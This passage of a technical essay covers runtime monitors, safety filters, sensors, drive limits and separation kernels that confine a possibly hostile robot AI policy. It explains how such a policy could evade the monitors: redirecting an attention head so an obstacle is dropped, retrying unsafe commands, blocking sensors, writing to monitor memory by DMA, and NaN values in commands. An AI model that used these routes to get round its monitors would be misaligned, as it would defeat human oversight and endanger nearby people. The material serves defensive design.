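|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex with a precomputed region | A proven fallback controller and its recoverable region | Test one predicted state | The region is smaller than the true recoverable set |
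| Simplex with simulated recovery | A fallback controller, a known safe end state and an accurate model | Simulate one recovery | Margins grow with the length of the recovery |
| Control barrier filter | A function h whose condition always has a solution | Solve one small optimisation | The filter may slow the machine earlier than necessary |
| Black-Box Simplex | A correct checker, an accurate model and a safe first plan | Check a whole sequence of commands | The monitor rejects good commands that come without a valid escape plan |

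The proofs behind these methods cover algorithms and models of machines, but not the program that runs on the robot. Phan and colleagues proved on paper that their rover never collides or runs out of power, and then implemented the rover in Matlab. Their proof assumes that the rover can stop instantly. Mehmood and colleagues wrote their reachability code in Python. A proof about the code would also have to cover rounding errors, unit conversions, missed deadlines and the compiler. Such a proof is realistic for the switching rule, which is short, but an online optimiser or a reachability library has much more code to verify.

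### Filters for vision-language-action models

Researchers began attaching control barrier filters to vision-language-action models in 2025. An early example, VLSA, protects only the end of the arm, and only from stationary obstacles. Whether such a filter still works when the policy is compromised depends largely on where the filter gets its information about hazards.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie et al., 2026) requires that the policy have no route to the motors except through the monitor. The set of commands the monitor accepts must also not depend on anything the policy supplies, apart from the record of what the machine has already done. If that set is reliable and the fallback is sound, the bound on safety violations stays the same when somebody replaces the policy with a hostile one, even in the middle of a task.

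*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that comes close to meeting this requirement. The filter builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space from depth sensors, then solves Poisson's equation over the free space to get a smooth function h that is zero on the surfaces of obstacles and positive between them. It protects the whole arm and any object in the gripper. Its guarantee assumes that the map covers all the space that obstacles occupy, that the arm follows the corrected speeds closely, and that a held object stays rigidly in place inside a known bounding volume. A hostile policy could break the last assumption by picking up something that swings.

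*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, which relies partly on the policy to identify hazards. A robot has to touch the object it is meant to pick up, so a filter cannot treat everything as an obstacle. KNOWS identifies the intended object by reading one of the policy's attention heads, a part of the network whose activity shows which region of the image the network is using. A separate tracker follows the objects, and the filter treats all of them except the target as obstacles. This is fast and works well with an uncompromised policy. However, a poisoned policy could direct that attention head at an object it is about to strike, and the filter would then remove that object from its list of obstacles.

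In *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), the filter locates the obstacle with a separate detection model and a depth camera. The policy's outputs therefore cannot change the filter's estimate of where the obstacle is, although the policy and the filter use the same cameras. The filter prevented every collision on a real arm, but at first the robot rarely finished its task. The filter's corrections moved it into positions that its training had never covered, and from there the policy could not continue the task. Training on demonstrations that reached the goal by several paths solved most of this problem. Huang and colleagues also discuss a 2025 method that only brakes along the policy's planned path. This method keeps the robot in familiar positions but cannot steer it around an obstacle.

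*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested a lookahead filter that uses an exact copy of the simulator to predict what each command will do. If the policy's first proposal looks unsafe, the filter simulates 15 alternatives from the same policy and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations. Because all 16 proposals come from the policy, a hostile policy can make every one of them harmful. The filter will then run the least harmful one unless one of its own two short fallback motions looks better. On one set of tasks, even an honest policy produced no safe option among 64 proposals in 43% of the decisions where its first proposal was unsafe.

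The table shows results for the same policy, π0.5, with each of these filters. SafeLIBERO and LIBERO-10 are sets of simulated household tasks, and SafeLIBERO adds obstacles. The KNOWS figures are averages over its four task suites with moving obstacles.

| Filter and test | Unsafe episodes, without and with filter | Task success, without and with filter | Picture of hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLPSA, SafeLIBERO | 76.9% → 8.8% | Higher with the filter | Depth sensors |
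| KNOWS, SafeLIBERO with moving obstacles | 76% → 27% | 69% → 69% | Object tracker, minus the policy's target |
| Huang and colleagues' filter, sponge task on a real arm | 100% → 0% | 30% → 5%, or 65–75% after varied training | Separate detector and depth camera |
| Huang and colleagues' filter, drawer task on a real arm | 100% → 0% | 45% → 5%, or 75–90% after varied training | Separate detector and depth camera |
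| Lookahead filter, LIBERO-10 | 29.5% → 6.0% | 88% → 83% | Exact simulator |

These tests do not show that any of the filters is ready to protect people. KNOWS still allowed collisions in about a quarter of episodes, and Park and colleagues describe its condition as a practical margin without a formal guarantee. KNOWS models only the end of the arm, so the elbow can still hit things. Its calculations averaged 49.3 milliseconds in a 50-millisecond cycle, leaving almost no room for slower ones. The result on the real arm is stronger, since all 240 filtered trials with familiar obstacles were free of collisions. That supports a collision rate below about 1.2% at 95% confidence, but only for similar tasks and for policies trying to complete them.

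The lookahead filter depends heavily on accurate measurements. On one set of tasks, a median error of 3.18 millimetres in the objects' positions removed 70% of its safety benefit. The filter also took 5 to 8 seconds on average when the first proposal looked unsafe, while the robot carries out each decision in a quarter of a second. Learned predictors would be faster, but Bolla found that they ranked the proposals barely better than chance. They could detect a dangerous situation but not identify which action would make it safer.

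Filters that learn the hazards themselves have a similar weakness. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested filters that follow written safety rules. They reduced collisions compared with the unfiltered policy, but on two of the tasks, collision rates remained high when the filter had to find the obstacles in camera images. Such a filter can be too unreliable for the trusted computing base even if it is independent of the policy.

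### What changes when the policy is an adversary

Hobbs and colleagues say that a runtime monitor should increase confidence in a system, not replace all confidence in the main controller. Their best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters, which in 2016 pulled an aircraft out of a dive after its student pilot passed out in a hard turn. The system's designers assumed that the pilot was usually right. The pilot can switch the system off or interrupt a recovery, and it does not act if one of its supporting systems has failed. These choices must be reversed for a hostile policy. The policy must have no way to disable the monitor or interrupt a recovery, and a failed component must trigger the fallback controller.

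An adversary can also keep the machine at the edge of the recoverable set, where every error in the model matters. Suppose the robot in the braking example carries a heavy load and slows at 1.5 m/s² instead of the assumed 2 m/s². If the policy approaches at 1 m/s, the robot still stops within 0.43 metres, so ordinary operation might never reveal the error. But a hostile policy can drive the robot at the permitted 1.81 m/s, so that it hits the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s.

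The margins therefore have to cover the worst combination of errors, even if it would almost never occur by chance. If the brakes might decelerate the robot at only 1.5 m/s², the delay might be 0.15 seconds and the policy might accelerate at 2 m/s² throughout that delay, the permitted speed at one metre drops from 1.81 to 1.24 m/s. This reduction of almost a third applies even when the policy is not compromised.

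Checks that are right most of the time are especially vulnerable because the policy can keep trying. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a monitor has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each unsafe command. If the errors are independent, a policy that tries ten unsafe commands has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through, and with 50 commands the chance rises to about 92%. An uncompromised policy causes the same problem if it proposes a new command after each rejection.

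Wan and colleagues have the monitor compute the whole set of commands it would accept before it considers any proposal. The relevant error is the probability that this set contains at least one unsafe command. They prove that this probability exactly equals the risk from the worst possible policy in a single cycle, even if that policy can observe the true state of the world and the accepted set. Over many cycles, the bound on total risk is the sum of the per-cycle probabilities. A monitor that runs 100 times a second completes 2.88 million cycles in an eight-hour shift, so an error probability of one in a billion per cycle gives a bound of about 0.3% per shift.

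A control barrier filter's condition defines the set of permitted commands. If the model and measurements are exact, a hostile policy cannot find a permitted command that takes the machine outside its limits. If the acceptance test is deterministic, all the statistical risk lies in the estimate of the machine's state and surroundings, and false sensor data can make that estimate wrong by any amount.

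Wan and colleagues also prove that no decision logic can make up for information the sensors don't provide. Suppose an arm is about to reach behind a box, and the monitor's sensors give the same readings whether or not somebody's hand is there. If the monitor allows the movement 90% of the time when the space is empty, it must also allow it 90% of the time when the hand is there. More computation cannot reduce that risk, so the designer has to add a sensor that covers the space behind the box or keep the arm out of it.

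## Sensors, motor cut-offs and the safe state

A false sensor reading or a route to the motors that bypasses the monitor can defeat it, even if its logic is perfect. The monitor also needs a safe state in which to put the machine after rejecting a command. An arm bolted to the floor can brake and stand still, but a walking humanoid that loses motor power falls over.

### What the monitor has to measure itself

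The monitor of a robot arm needs the angle, speed and torque of every joint, and the distance to the nearest person. It uses the angles and the known lengths of the links to calculate where each part of the arm is. It also subtracts the torques due to gravity and the arm's own acceleration from the measured torques. Any remainder means the arm is pressing on something or its load is heavier than assumed.

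A compromised policy could hide a hazard from a monitor that relies on the policy's picture of the room, though that picture may be richer than what these sensors provide. The KNOWS filter has this weakness. Even an uncompromised policy is a poor source of information for the monitor, because its perception errors cause its motion errors. If a printed pattern makes the network fail to detect a worker, the network may command a motion through the place where the worker stands, and a monitor that relies on the same network will approve it.

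A safety-rated joint often has two encoders, one on the motor and one behind the gearbox. With a gear ratio of 100, fifty turns of the motor should move the joint by half a turn. If the readings disagree, an encoder has failed or the gearbox has slipped, and the monitor stops the arm without diagnosing the fault.

The electronics behind the sensors usually have two channels as well. Two processors evaluate each reading separately, and either one can stop the motors. Engineers grade such safety functions by performance level. Level d, a common requirement for robots, means less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous running. That figure covers random hardware faults, such as a failing chip, and does not measure how often an attacker will succeed.

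Many installations measure the distance to people with a safety laser scanner, which sweeps a pulsed beam through one plane and times the echoes. With a pulse every half degree, neighbouring pulses are 3.5 centimetres apart at four metres, which is close enough together to hit a leg but not always a finger. The scanner normally confirms an object over at least two sweeps, so with 40-millisecond sweeps it responds in about 80 milliseconds. This is most of the 0.1 seconds allowed for the whole system's reaction in the earlier protective-distance example. In a dusty hall, an installer may require more sweeps to avoid false alarms, and each extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres to the protective distance.

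The figures below are typical of commercial devices, and individual models differ.

| Device | Detection limits | Response time | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laser scanner | People within 3 to 9 m, across about 270° | From about 80 ms | Anything above or below its plane, or behind an object |
| Light curtain | A finger (14 mm) or hand (30 mm) crossing the beams | 10 to 30 ms | Anyone already past the beams |
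| Safety radar | Moving people within about 5 m | About 100 ms | Exact position, and people behind metal |
| Dual joint encoders | A small fraction of a degree | A few ms | People, loads and bent tools |
| Joint torque sensors | Forces that twist the joint | A few ms | Anything before contact |

These devices measure distance or motion, and most cannot tell a person from a pallet. Agility Robotics, the American company that makes the humanoid robot Digit, therefore adds a neural network. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, its fifth-generation robot detects people with software running on an onboard NVIDIA IGX Thor computer. The company wants to measure how well such models perform, detect their failures and keep checking them after deployment.

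Such a detector is independent of the policy, but it adds another hard-to-verify network to the trusted computing base. A hostile policy could also approach people from angles or in lighting where the detector is least reliable.

### When a sensor is blinded or deceived

The monitor's proof assumes that the true state lies within the error margins of the sensor readings. Blinding a sensor removes the reading, while deceiving it produces a plausible reading that is wrong by more than those margins.

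Blinding is the easier problem because a well-designed monitor treats a missing reading as a person at the closest possible distance and stops the machine. Scanners check their own front windows for dirt, and an installer can set the scanner to monitor a fixed feature such as a wall. If the scanner no longer detects the wall where it should be, somebody has moved or covered the scanner.

Detecting a deceived sensor requires a second source of information. Two identical scanners protect against a broken part, but the same trick may fool both. A scanner and a radar rely on different physics, so at least one of them is more likely to give a correct reading. The monitor should act on the shorter of the two measured distances, because an attacker must then fool both sensors to hide a person. The drawback is that a false alarm from either sensor stops the machine, and a hostile policy may trigger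 such alarms on purpose.

If two sensors each miss a person once in a thousand times and the misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million times. A compromised policy can destroy that independence without touching either sensor, for instance by holding a large metal box in front of both. Sensors mounted around the room help, since one arm cannot easily block them all. According to 智东西's *英伟达发布首个全栈物理AI安全系统，Agility率先上车* (2026), NVIDIA's Halos safety system uses external cameras and AI agents to extend a robot's own sensing in this way. The cameras and their network link then become part of the trusted computing base.

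Plausibility checks compare a sensor reading with what is physically possible. Somebody walking at 1.6 m/s covers 6.4 centimetres in a 40-millisecond sweep, so a person who was one metre away in one sweep cannot be five metres away in the next. If the readings show such a jump, the monitor should treat the person as still nearby and extend the edge of the area where they could be by 6.4 centimetres per sweep. Similarly, if a joint's sensor shows no motion while its motor draws a large current, either the joint is jammed or the reading is wrong.

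These checks mostly turn a hidden error into an unnecessary stop. They cannot recover the true values if all the sensor readings are false but consistent, and they can miss a slow drift that stays within plausible limits. Wan and colleagues' result about the hand behind the box also applies to these checks.

### The only route to the motors

The monitor's decision matters only if nothing else can control the motor drives. A drive is the power electronics that turn a command into current for one motor. Besides ordinary commands, it may accept firmware updates, settings changes, test commands from a service port and brake-release signals. A compromised policy that can reach any of these inputs may be able to bypass the monitor. The separation kernel has to assign the devices connected to these inputs so that the policy's partition cannot access them, and the wiring has to maintain the same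 separation.

Messages between the controller and the drives also need protection. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit uses FailSafe over EtherCAT, a protocol that carries safety messages over an ordinary industrial network. In protocols of this type, each message carries a checksum and a connection identifier, and a timer detects missing messages. The receiver enters its safe state if a message is corrupted or late, so the cables and switches between the two ends don't have to be trusted.

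That argument covers accidental errors but not deliberate forgery. Anyone who can write freely to the network can calculate a valid checksum, because it is not a cryptographic signature. If the policy's partition controls the network port, the designer has to add authentication or give the safety messages their own wires.

### Limits inside the drive

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61800-5-2 defines safety functions that run in the drive itself. The table lists four that matter for a robot.

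| Function | What the drive does | What the machine can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Safe torque off | Removes the power that produces torque | Coast, or drop under gravity |
| Safe stop 1 | Brakes the motor, then applies safe torque off | Move while it brakes |
| Safely limited speed | Keeps the motor below a set speed | Push hard at low speed |
| Safely limited torque | Keeps the motor below a set torque | Move fast if little resists it |

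Safe torque off requires the least trust in software. A motor turns because transistors in the drive switch current through its windings in a precise order. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals, typically through two independent circuits, so the motor can no longer drive itself. If two transistors fail at the wrong moment, a permanent-magnet motor can still jerk by up to 180 degrees divided by its number of pole pairs. With ten pole pairs and a 100:1 gearbox, the joint moves less than a fifth of a degree.

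Limiting speed needs only enough software to compare an encoder reading with a stored number and trigger a stop. This software runs on the drive's own small processors, so it keeps working if an attacker breaks the separation kernel, fills the shared memory or crashes the central computer, as long as nobody can change the stored number. A speed limit that runs on the central computer depends on the kernel, the shared memory and the computer itself.

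Drive-level limits can slow an arm more than safety requires, because each drive monitors only its own joint. For example, an arm might have two 0.4-metre links and a speed limit of 0.25 m/s at the tip. When the arm is stretched out, the tip's speed is up to 0.8 times the shoulder's turning rate in radians per second plus 0.4 times the elbow's. If both joints have the same limit, it must be 0.25/1.2 = 0.21 radians per second, or about 12 degrees per second. When only the elbow moves, the tip then reaches just 0.08 m/s, a third of the safe speed. A central monitor can calculate the tip's actual speed and allow the full 0.25 m/s.

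Torque limits have a similar problem. Leaving gravity aside, a shoulder limited to 100 newton-metres can push with 125 newtons at a reach of 0.8 metres. The same torque produces 500 newtons at 0.2 metres from the joint, far above the 140 newtons that the standard allows on a clamped hand. A drive also cannot detect whether anyone is nearby.

A sensible design uses both. The drives enforce fixed speed limits that hold whatever happens on the central computer, and the monitor sets lower limits that depend on where people are. An attacker who defeats the monitor can then run the motors up to the drives' limits, but not at their full speed.

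### When stopping is not safe

Cutting power usually puts a stationary arm in a safe state, provided that spring-loaded brakes hold it against gravity. In industrial practice, a category 0 stop cuts power immediately, while a category 1 stop brakes under power and then cuts the power. Stopping even a stationary arm can cause harm. Brakes that lock while the arm is pressing a hand against a table keep the hand trapped, and a vacuum gripper may drop its load when it loses power.

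Choosing a safe state is harder for a robot that is lifting a patient, because both letting go and freezing halfway could hurt the patient. The limits discussed earlier do not apply, because ISO 10218-1 (*Robotics*, 2025) excludes medical and healthcare robots. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) advises engineers to define an approved way to exit each action and to test it by withdrawing permission at random moments. If the policy is hostile, the tests should also search for the worst moment to withdraw permission, because the policy can choose when to make the monitor intervene.

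If a drone's motors are cut at a height of ten metres, it hits the ground at about 14 m/s. Hovering is safe only until the battery runs down, so the fallback controller has to land the drone. Landing requires working motors, a good estimate of height and a clear place below.

Humanoids are an intermediate case, because cutting power to their motors can make them fall. Digit is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 65 kilograms, and MIT Technology Review describes one collapsing face down onto a concrete floor at a trade fair. If a robot of that height toppled like a rigid, uniform rod, its head would reach the floor at about 7 m/s. This is a rough estimate, since a real robot would also buckle at the knees, but it is more than ten times the 0.54 m/s that the earlier example allowed against a chest. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a category 0 stop, which cuts motor power immediately,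 may be more dangerous on a walking humanoid than the hazard that triggered it.

### Predicting whether a humanoid can stop

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a "safe-stoppable envelope", a recoverable set for emergency stops. It contains the states from which a given fallback controller has at least a chosen probability of bringing the robot to a stable stance without a fall or forbidden collision. Computing this set exactly is intractable for a humanoid, so Sun and colleagues simulate the stop from many states and train a neural network to predict whether it will succeed. The network can trigger the stop before the robot leaves the envelope.

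Their simulations concentrate on states near the boundary, where mistakes are most likely, but cover only states that arise in a known task and environment. They also assume a well-trained task policy with a high success rate. A hostile policy can deliberately enter other states, where no evidence supports the network's predictions.

Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, tried to remove the dependence on a particular task. They trained one stopping controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid, along with two networks that predict whether a stop is still possible. One estimates the probability of success, and the other estimates how close the robot will come to falling. The robot attempts the stop only if both estimates have been favorable over several consecutive readings. Otherwise, it goes into damping, in which the joints resist motion but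 no longer keep the robot upright.

In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement. Its success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s and declined between 2 and 3 m/s. The combined check wrongly approved 3.89% of the states from which the stop would fail, and 99.78% of its approvals were correct. If these figures describe the same trials, the check also rejected about a third of the states from which the robot could have stopped, and would have let it fall.

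The averages are a poor guide to the risk from a hostile policy. Long and colleagues also triggered the stop near the riskiest moment of each of 59 simulated motion clips, ten times per clip. The stop failed in 9 of 510 attempts on the clips with the easiest rating in their risk estimate, and in all 30 attempts on the hardest. A policy trying to make the robot fall on somebody can choose a motion like the hardest ones. A speed limit alone does not rule out failure.

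### How this weakens the guarantee

The induction behind the monitor requires a fallback that works from every state the monitor allows. An arm can use a short braking routine, but a humanoid needs a balance controller that keeps running, so the controller, its tilt sensors, the leg drives and the battery all join the trusted computing base. If the only evidence is that stopping works 96% of the time, the designer can no longer conclude that the machine stays within its limits for every sequence of commands. At best, the designer gets a probability that it does, and the policy can influence that probability by choosing the state in which the stop begins.

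Failures of the monitor itself are also more serious on a walking robot than on an arm. On an arm, a simple timer circuit can stop the motors if the monitor crashes or misses its deadline, which is a safe response to many attacks on the kernel, memory or timing. Stopping the motors this way makes a walking robot fall. When Agility Robotics connected its Digit robot to an external safety controller, the robot fell if communication failed. The company later moved a dedicated safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until Digit has come to a controlled halt.

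A designer can restore part of the guarantee by restricting the policy to slow movements and stable postures from which the robot can stop reliably, or by giving the robot a wide, wheeled base. Physical barriers avoid the problem entirely, because a robot that falls inside an empty cell hurts nobody.

### What the makers offer, and the missing standard

Agility Robotics has kept every Digit deployed so far behind barriers, but in September 2026 it unveiled Digit 5, which is meant to work without them. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision with somebody nearby. Sitting is promising because a seated robot has less far to fall and may be able to stay seated without power, but sitting down under control takes time and working motors. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500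 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) adds that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on a handheld stop device and on sensing beyond the robot, and that Digit 5 will ship in 2027.

Other companies try to make the fall less harmful. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* describes a controller for up to 30 joints that uses damping in the drives to turn an unavoidable fall into a guided one. Because the damping runs in the drives, it could keep working after the loss of the central computer. Synapticon sells the product and gives no measurements of how hard the robot lands. The emergency stop on Rainbow Robotics' RBQ robot also puts all joints into high damping. In its *emergency stop procedures*, the company tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about a metre on flat ground.

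Humanoids are poorly suited to keeping their distance. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, the roboticist Melonee Wise points out that a humanoid's value lies in touching things, while mobile robots have mainly relied on avoiding them. Generative Bionics, an Italian company, is giving its Gene.01 humanoid independent safety controls and a skin that senses force, contact and proximity. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) reports that shipyard tests are due in early 2027. Such a skin can detect contact that a joint torque sensor might miss, but it cannot keep the robot upright.

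No international safety standard for these machines is in force yet. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, which it describes as having "actively controlled stability". It was a working draft in June 2025, and ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft under consultation, still several steps from publication. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. The ISO draft covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it will not apply to homes or shops. It covers only the robot itself, but ISO plans a second part for complete applications.

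China has moved faster on some points. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect in April 2027, according to 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They require the robot to update its measurements of its own body at least 200 times a second and to recalculate its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds. These are performance requirements, but a fallback balance controller would have to meet similar deadlines even while a hostile policy competes for the same chip. In December 2026, China's industry ministry opened a consultation on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including standards for electrical and mechanical safety, according to 周 and 张's Xinhua report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026).

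The new Chinese standards also recommend a maximum speed of 0.5 m/s near people. This limits walking speed, but not the speed of a fall. In the rigid-rod model, the head of a 1.8-metre robot passes 0.5 m/s before the robot has tilted six degrees.

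## How a separation kernel confines the policy

Even correct limits, logic and sensors give no protection if an attacker can overwrite them. When the policy and the monitor share a chip, a separation kernel has to block the policy's partition from accessing the monitor's memory and devices while still letting motion commands through.

### Separate machines inside one machine

*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) proposed treating a secure computer as a set of separate boxes joined by a few known wires. A box can hold any amount of untrustworthy software, because that software can affect another box only by sending something down a wire. A separation kernel recreates this arrangement on one processor. Each program runs in a partition that it cannot distinguish from a machine of its own, and the kernel passes messages between partitions only through permitted channels.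 Trusted components such as the monitor, rather than the kernel, check the messages.

One of Rushby's examples, a device that encrypts network traffic, closely resembles the robot case. Software on the host's side sends user data through a cipher, but some information, such as packet headers, has to bypass the cipher unencrypted. The host-side software is too large to verify and might leak user data through the bypass, so Rushby puts a small "censor" there to check that each message looks like a legitimate protocol exchange. The monitor is similarly placed between a large policy and the motors.

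Rushby also defined what the kernel has to achieve. Let M(x) be everything the monitor's partition can observe when the whole machine is in state x. Now cut the permitted channels by giving each side a private copy of any memory they share. If an operation by the policy then takes the machine from state x to state y, the kernel must ensure that

M(y) = M(x)

If this holds for every operation, and similar conditions hold for devices, then the channels the designer cut were the only ones.

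This condition covers the contents of the monitor's partition but not its speed. In a working kernel that Rushby describes, each partition kept the processor until it yielded voluntarily. That was acceptable on a single-purpose machine, but a hostile policy would never yield, so a robot's kernel also has to limit each partition's processor time.

That early kernel ran on a PDP-11 minicomputer and occupied about 5,000 words of memory. According to DeLong and Rudina's *MILS Architectural Approach Supporting Trustworthiness of the IIoT Solutions*, Rushby proposed kernels for safety in 1989, and the aviation industry adopted partitioned computers in the 1990s. The MILS approach, named in the early 2000s, divides a design into ever smaller components until the design's security depends on only a few simple ones.

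### Following a hostile write

Suppose an attacker controls everything in the policy's partition, including its copy of Linux, and wants to raise the monitor's stored speed limit from 0.25 to 2.5 m/s. Suppose the attacker also knows the physical address where the limit is stored.

The attacker's most direct option is an ordinary write to the speed limit's address. The processor translates every address a program uses through page tables, which map memory typically in 4-kilobyte blocks. Linux controls one set of tables, so the attacker can change it freely. Arm processors then apply a second set, which only the hypervisor can change, as Martins and Pinto (2023) explain in *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems*. The policy's second set has no entry for the monitor's memory, so the processor stops the write and passes control to the hypervisor,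 leaving the speed limit at 0.25.

Page tables also protect the control registers of devices, which software reaches through memory addresses. This works only if different partitions' registers are in different pages. Martins and Pinto point out that the controls for clocks, resets and power may share a page. If the policy's partition had access to such a page, it could stop the clock of the monitor's network controller. The hypervisor can handle these registers itself, but this adds code to the trusted computing base.

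The attacker might next try to make the kernel change the second set of tables. In the seL4 microkernel, this requires a capability, which is a reference to one object, such as a page of memory, together with the right to use it in certain ways. The kernel stores and protects the capabilities and aborts any operation they do not authorise (Heiser, 2020, *The seL4 Microkernel*). The policy's partition has no capability for the monitor's page and cannot forge one.

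Capabilities also prevent a subtler attack called the confused deputy. For example, if a logging service can write to any file on the monitor's side and accepts file names from the policy, the policy could name the file that stores the speed limit, and the service would overwrite it. In a capability system, the policy would have to pass the service a capability for that file instead of a name, and it doesn't have one.

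seL4 also defends against attempts to exhaust the kernel's memory. To have the kernel create something, such as a new thread, a program must supply the memory from its own share (Heiser 2026, *seL4*). The policy can therefore use up only its own memory.

### Devices that write to memory themselves

Many devices use direct memory access, which lets them read and write memory without going through the CPU. An attacker can program the graphics processor to overwrite the monitor's speed limit with "2.5", and the CPU's page tables will not stop it. Qiu and Mao (2023), in *IOMMU solutions for seL4*, warn that such a device can overwrite any memory it can address.

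Rushby's example kernel avoided the problem by banning direct memory access altogether. A robot policy cannot work without it, because the graphics processor may have to read 6 gigabytes for every pass through a network with 3 billion two-byte parameters.

Modern systems use an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) to apply page tables to devices. The kernel controls these tables and gives the graphics processor entries only for the policy's own memory, so the IOMMU blocks the processor from copying data to the monitor's page.

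Designers cannot assume that an IOMMU restricts which memory devices can access. Google's pKVM is a hypervisor meant to withstand an attacker who takes over its host Linux system. According to its developers' patch notes on LWN, a Linux news site, the host can still tell a graphics processor to access the hypervisor's memory. Saleh (2026), in *KVM*, posted the seventh version of a proposed fix in July 2026. Microkit, a small operating system built on seL4, left the IOMMU disabled on x86-64 processors until a 2026 update, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Microkit Release 2.3.0*. The release notes list the new support only for x86-64, while many robot computers use Arm chips. According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs about seL4 also assume that devices with direct memory access are either absent or well behaved.

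On some boards, even a working IOMMU cannot distinguish between certain devices, according to QNX's *Isolation of DMA devices*. If the graphics processor and the controller for the motor network share one identifier, the graphics processor can write to any memory that controller can. No software setting can separate the two, so the designer has to choose another board.

An attacker could also try to cut the monitor off from its sensors. A laser scanner signals new data with an interrupt, which makes the processor pause its current work and run a handler. In Microkit, each hardware interrupt can go to only one partition, and the kernel blocks repeats until that partition acknowledges it, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Microkit User Manual* (2026). The policy's partition therefore cannot take over or disable the scanner's interrupts. It can still make its own devices raise interrupts rapidly,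 which may delay a monitor on the same processor core.

### What the policy is allowed to send

The attacker can always write to the command channel, because the robot can't work without it. The simplest such channel is a block of memory that the policy can write to and the monitor can only read. A second block, which the policy can only read, carries status messages back. In Microkit, these memory permissions determine the direction of the data, since the signals used to indicate new data can travel either way.

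Microkit also offers calls that carry up to 64 words of data. The kernel copies the message and reliably identifies the channel it came from, but does not inspect the contents. Calls work well for single commands, but shared memory is better for longer chunks. It also lets the monitor read on its own schedule, so sending more messages does not give the monitor more work.

Either way, the monitor has to parse bytes chosen by an attacker, and a bug in the parser could let the attacker take over the monitor without compromising the kernel. The format should therefore be as rigid as possible. For an arm with seven joints, half a second of motion at 100 commands per second is a table of 50 rows and seven columns. With four bytes per entry and a four-byte sequence number, it takes 1,404 bytes and fits in one memory page. The format needs no text, pointers or length fields. The monitor keeps its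 own count of which row comes next, because an index supplied by the policy could point outside the table.

Number formats can also cause a monitor to accept invalid speeds. Floating-point numbers include a special value called "not a number", and any test of whether it is greater than another number returns false. A monitor that rejects speeds greater than the limit would therefore accept it. Integers have no such value, but the most negative 32-bit integer has no positive counterpart, so a program that takes its absolute value may get a negative number, which is below any speed limit. The monitor should instead check that each entry lies between a minimum and a maximum.

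The policy may change a row while the monitor is copying it, so the copy can mix old and new values. This does no harm if the monitor checks the finished copy, because the policy could have sent the same mixture as a command.

*Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot architecture that adds a checksum, a sequence number and a timestamp to every message. These catch corrupted, repeated and late messages but, like the checksums on the motor network, do not stop deliberate forgery. The architecture also has a channel for changing settings such as servo gains and force limits while the robot is in service. Applications on the Linux side declare the permitted range of each setting, so a compromised policy there could declare far too wide a range. A separate safety partition checks these changes against its own envelope, and if the Linux side is hostile, the system can rely only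 on that check.

### Graphics processors and neural accelerators

The processors that run the policy's neural network are especially hard to include in the trusted computing base because their drivers are large. Drivers make up about 70% of the Linux kernel's code and cause most operating-system failures, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Research on Device Drivers*.

Drivers for simpler devices can be much smaller. Heiser reports that an Ethernet driver written for an seL4-based system has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same controller has 4,775. A small Ethernet driver would help the monitor, which often reaches the motors through an Ethernet-based network. For graphics, the seL4 developers run a Linux driver inside a virtual machine, and *TS R&D Update* (Heiser, 2025) lists only 2D support. Heiser warns against using reused Linux drivers like this one for safety-critical devices.

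If the monitor used the same accelerator as the policy, a hostile policy could keep the accelerator busy or tamper with the data and programs in its memory. The usual rule is therefore to give accelerators entirely to the policy's partition and confine them with an IOMMU.

This rule limits what the monitor can do. A neural network that detects people, like the one on Agility's fifth-generation Digit, needs either its own accelerator or enough CPU time. Running it on the policy's accelerator would make the monitor depend on hardware the attacker controls.

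### Choosing a design

Nesti and colleagues describe hypervisors as the de facto solution for mixed-criticality systems, partly because a small code base leaves attackers less to exploit. The table compares a separate safety processor with three ways of dividing one chip. The line counts are from Martins and Pinto.

| Design | Trusted software that both sides share | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
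| Microkernel | seL4: about 14,800 lines | Developers have to build most services themselves |
| Static partitioning hypervisor | Bao: about 8,400 lines; Jailhouse: about 12,000 | One partition cannot use another's idle processor cores |
| ARINC 653 system | Depends on the product | Unused time slots go to waste |
| Separate safety processor | None | Extra hardware and a slower link |

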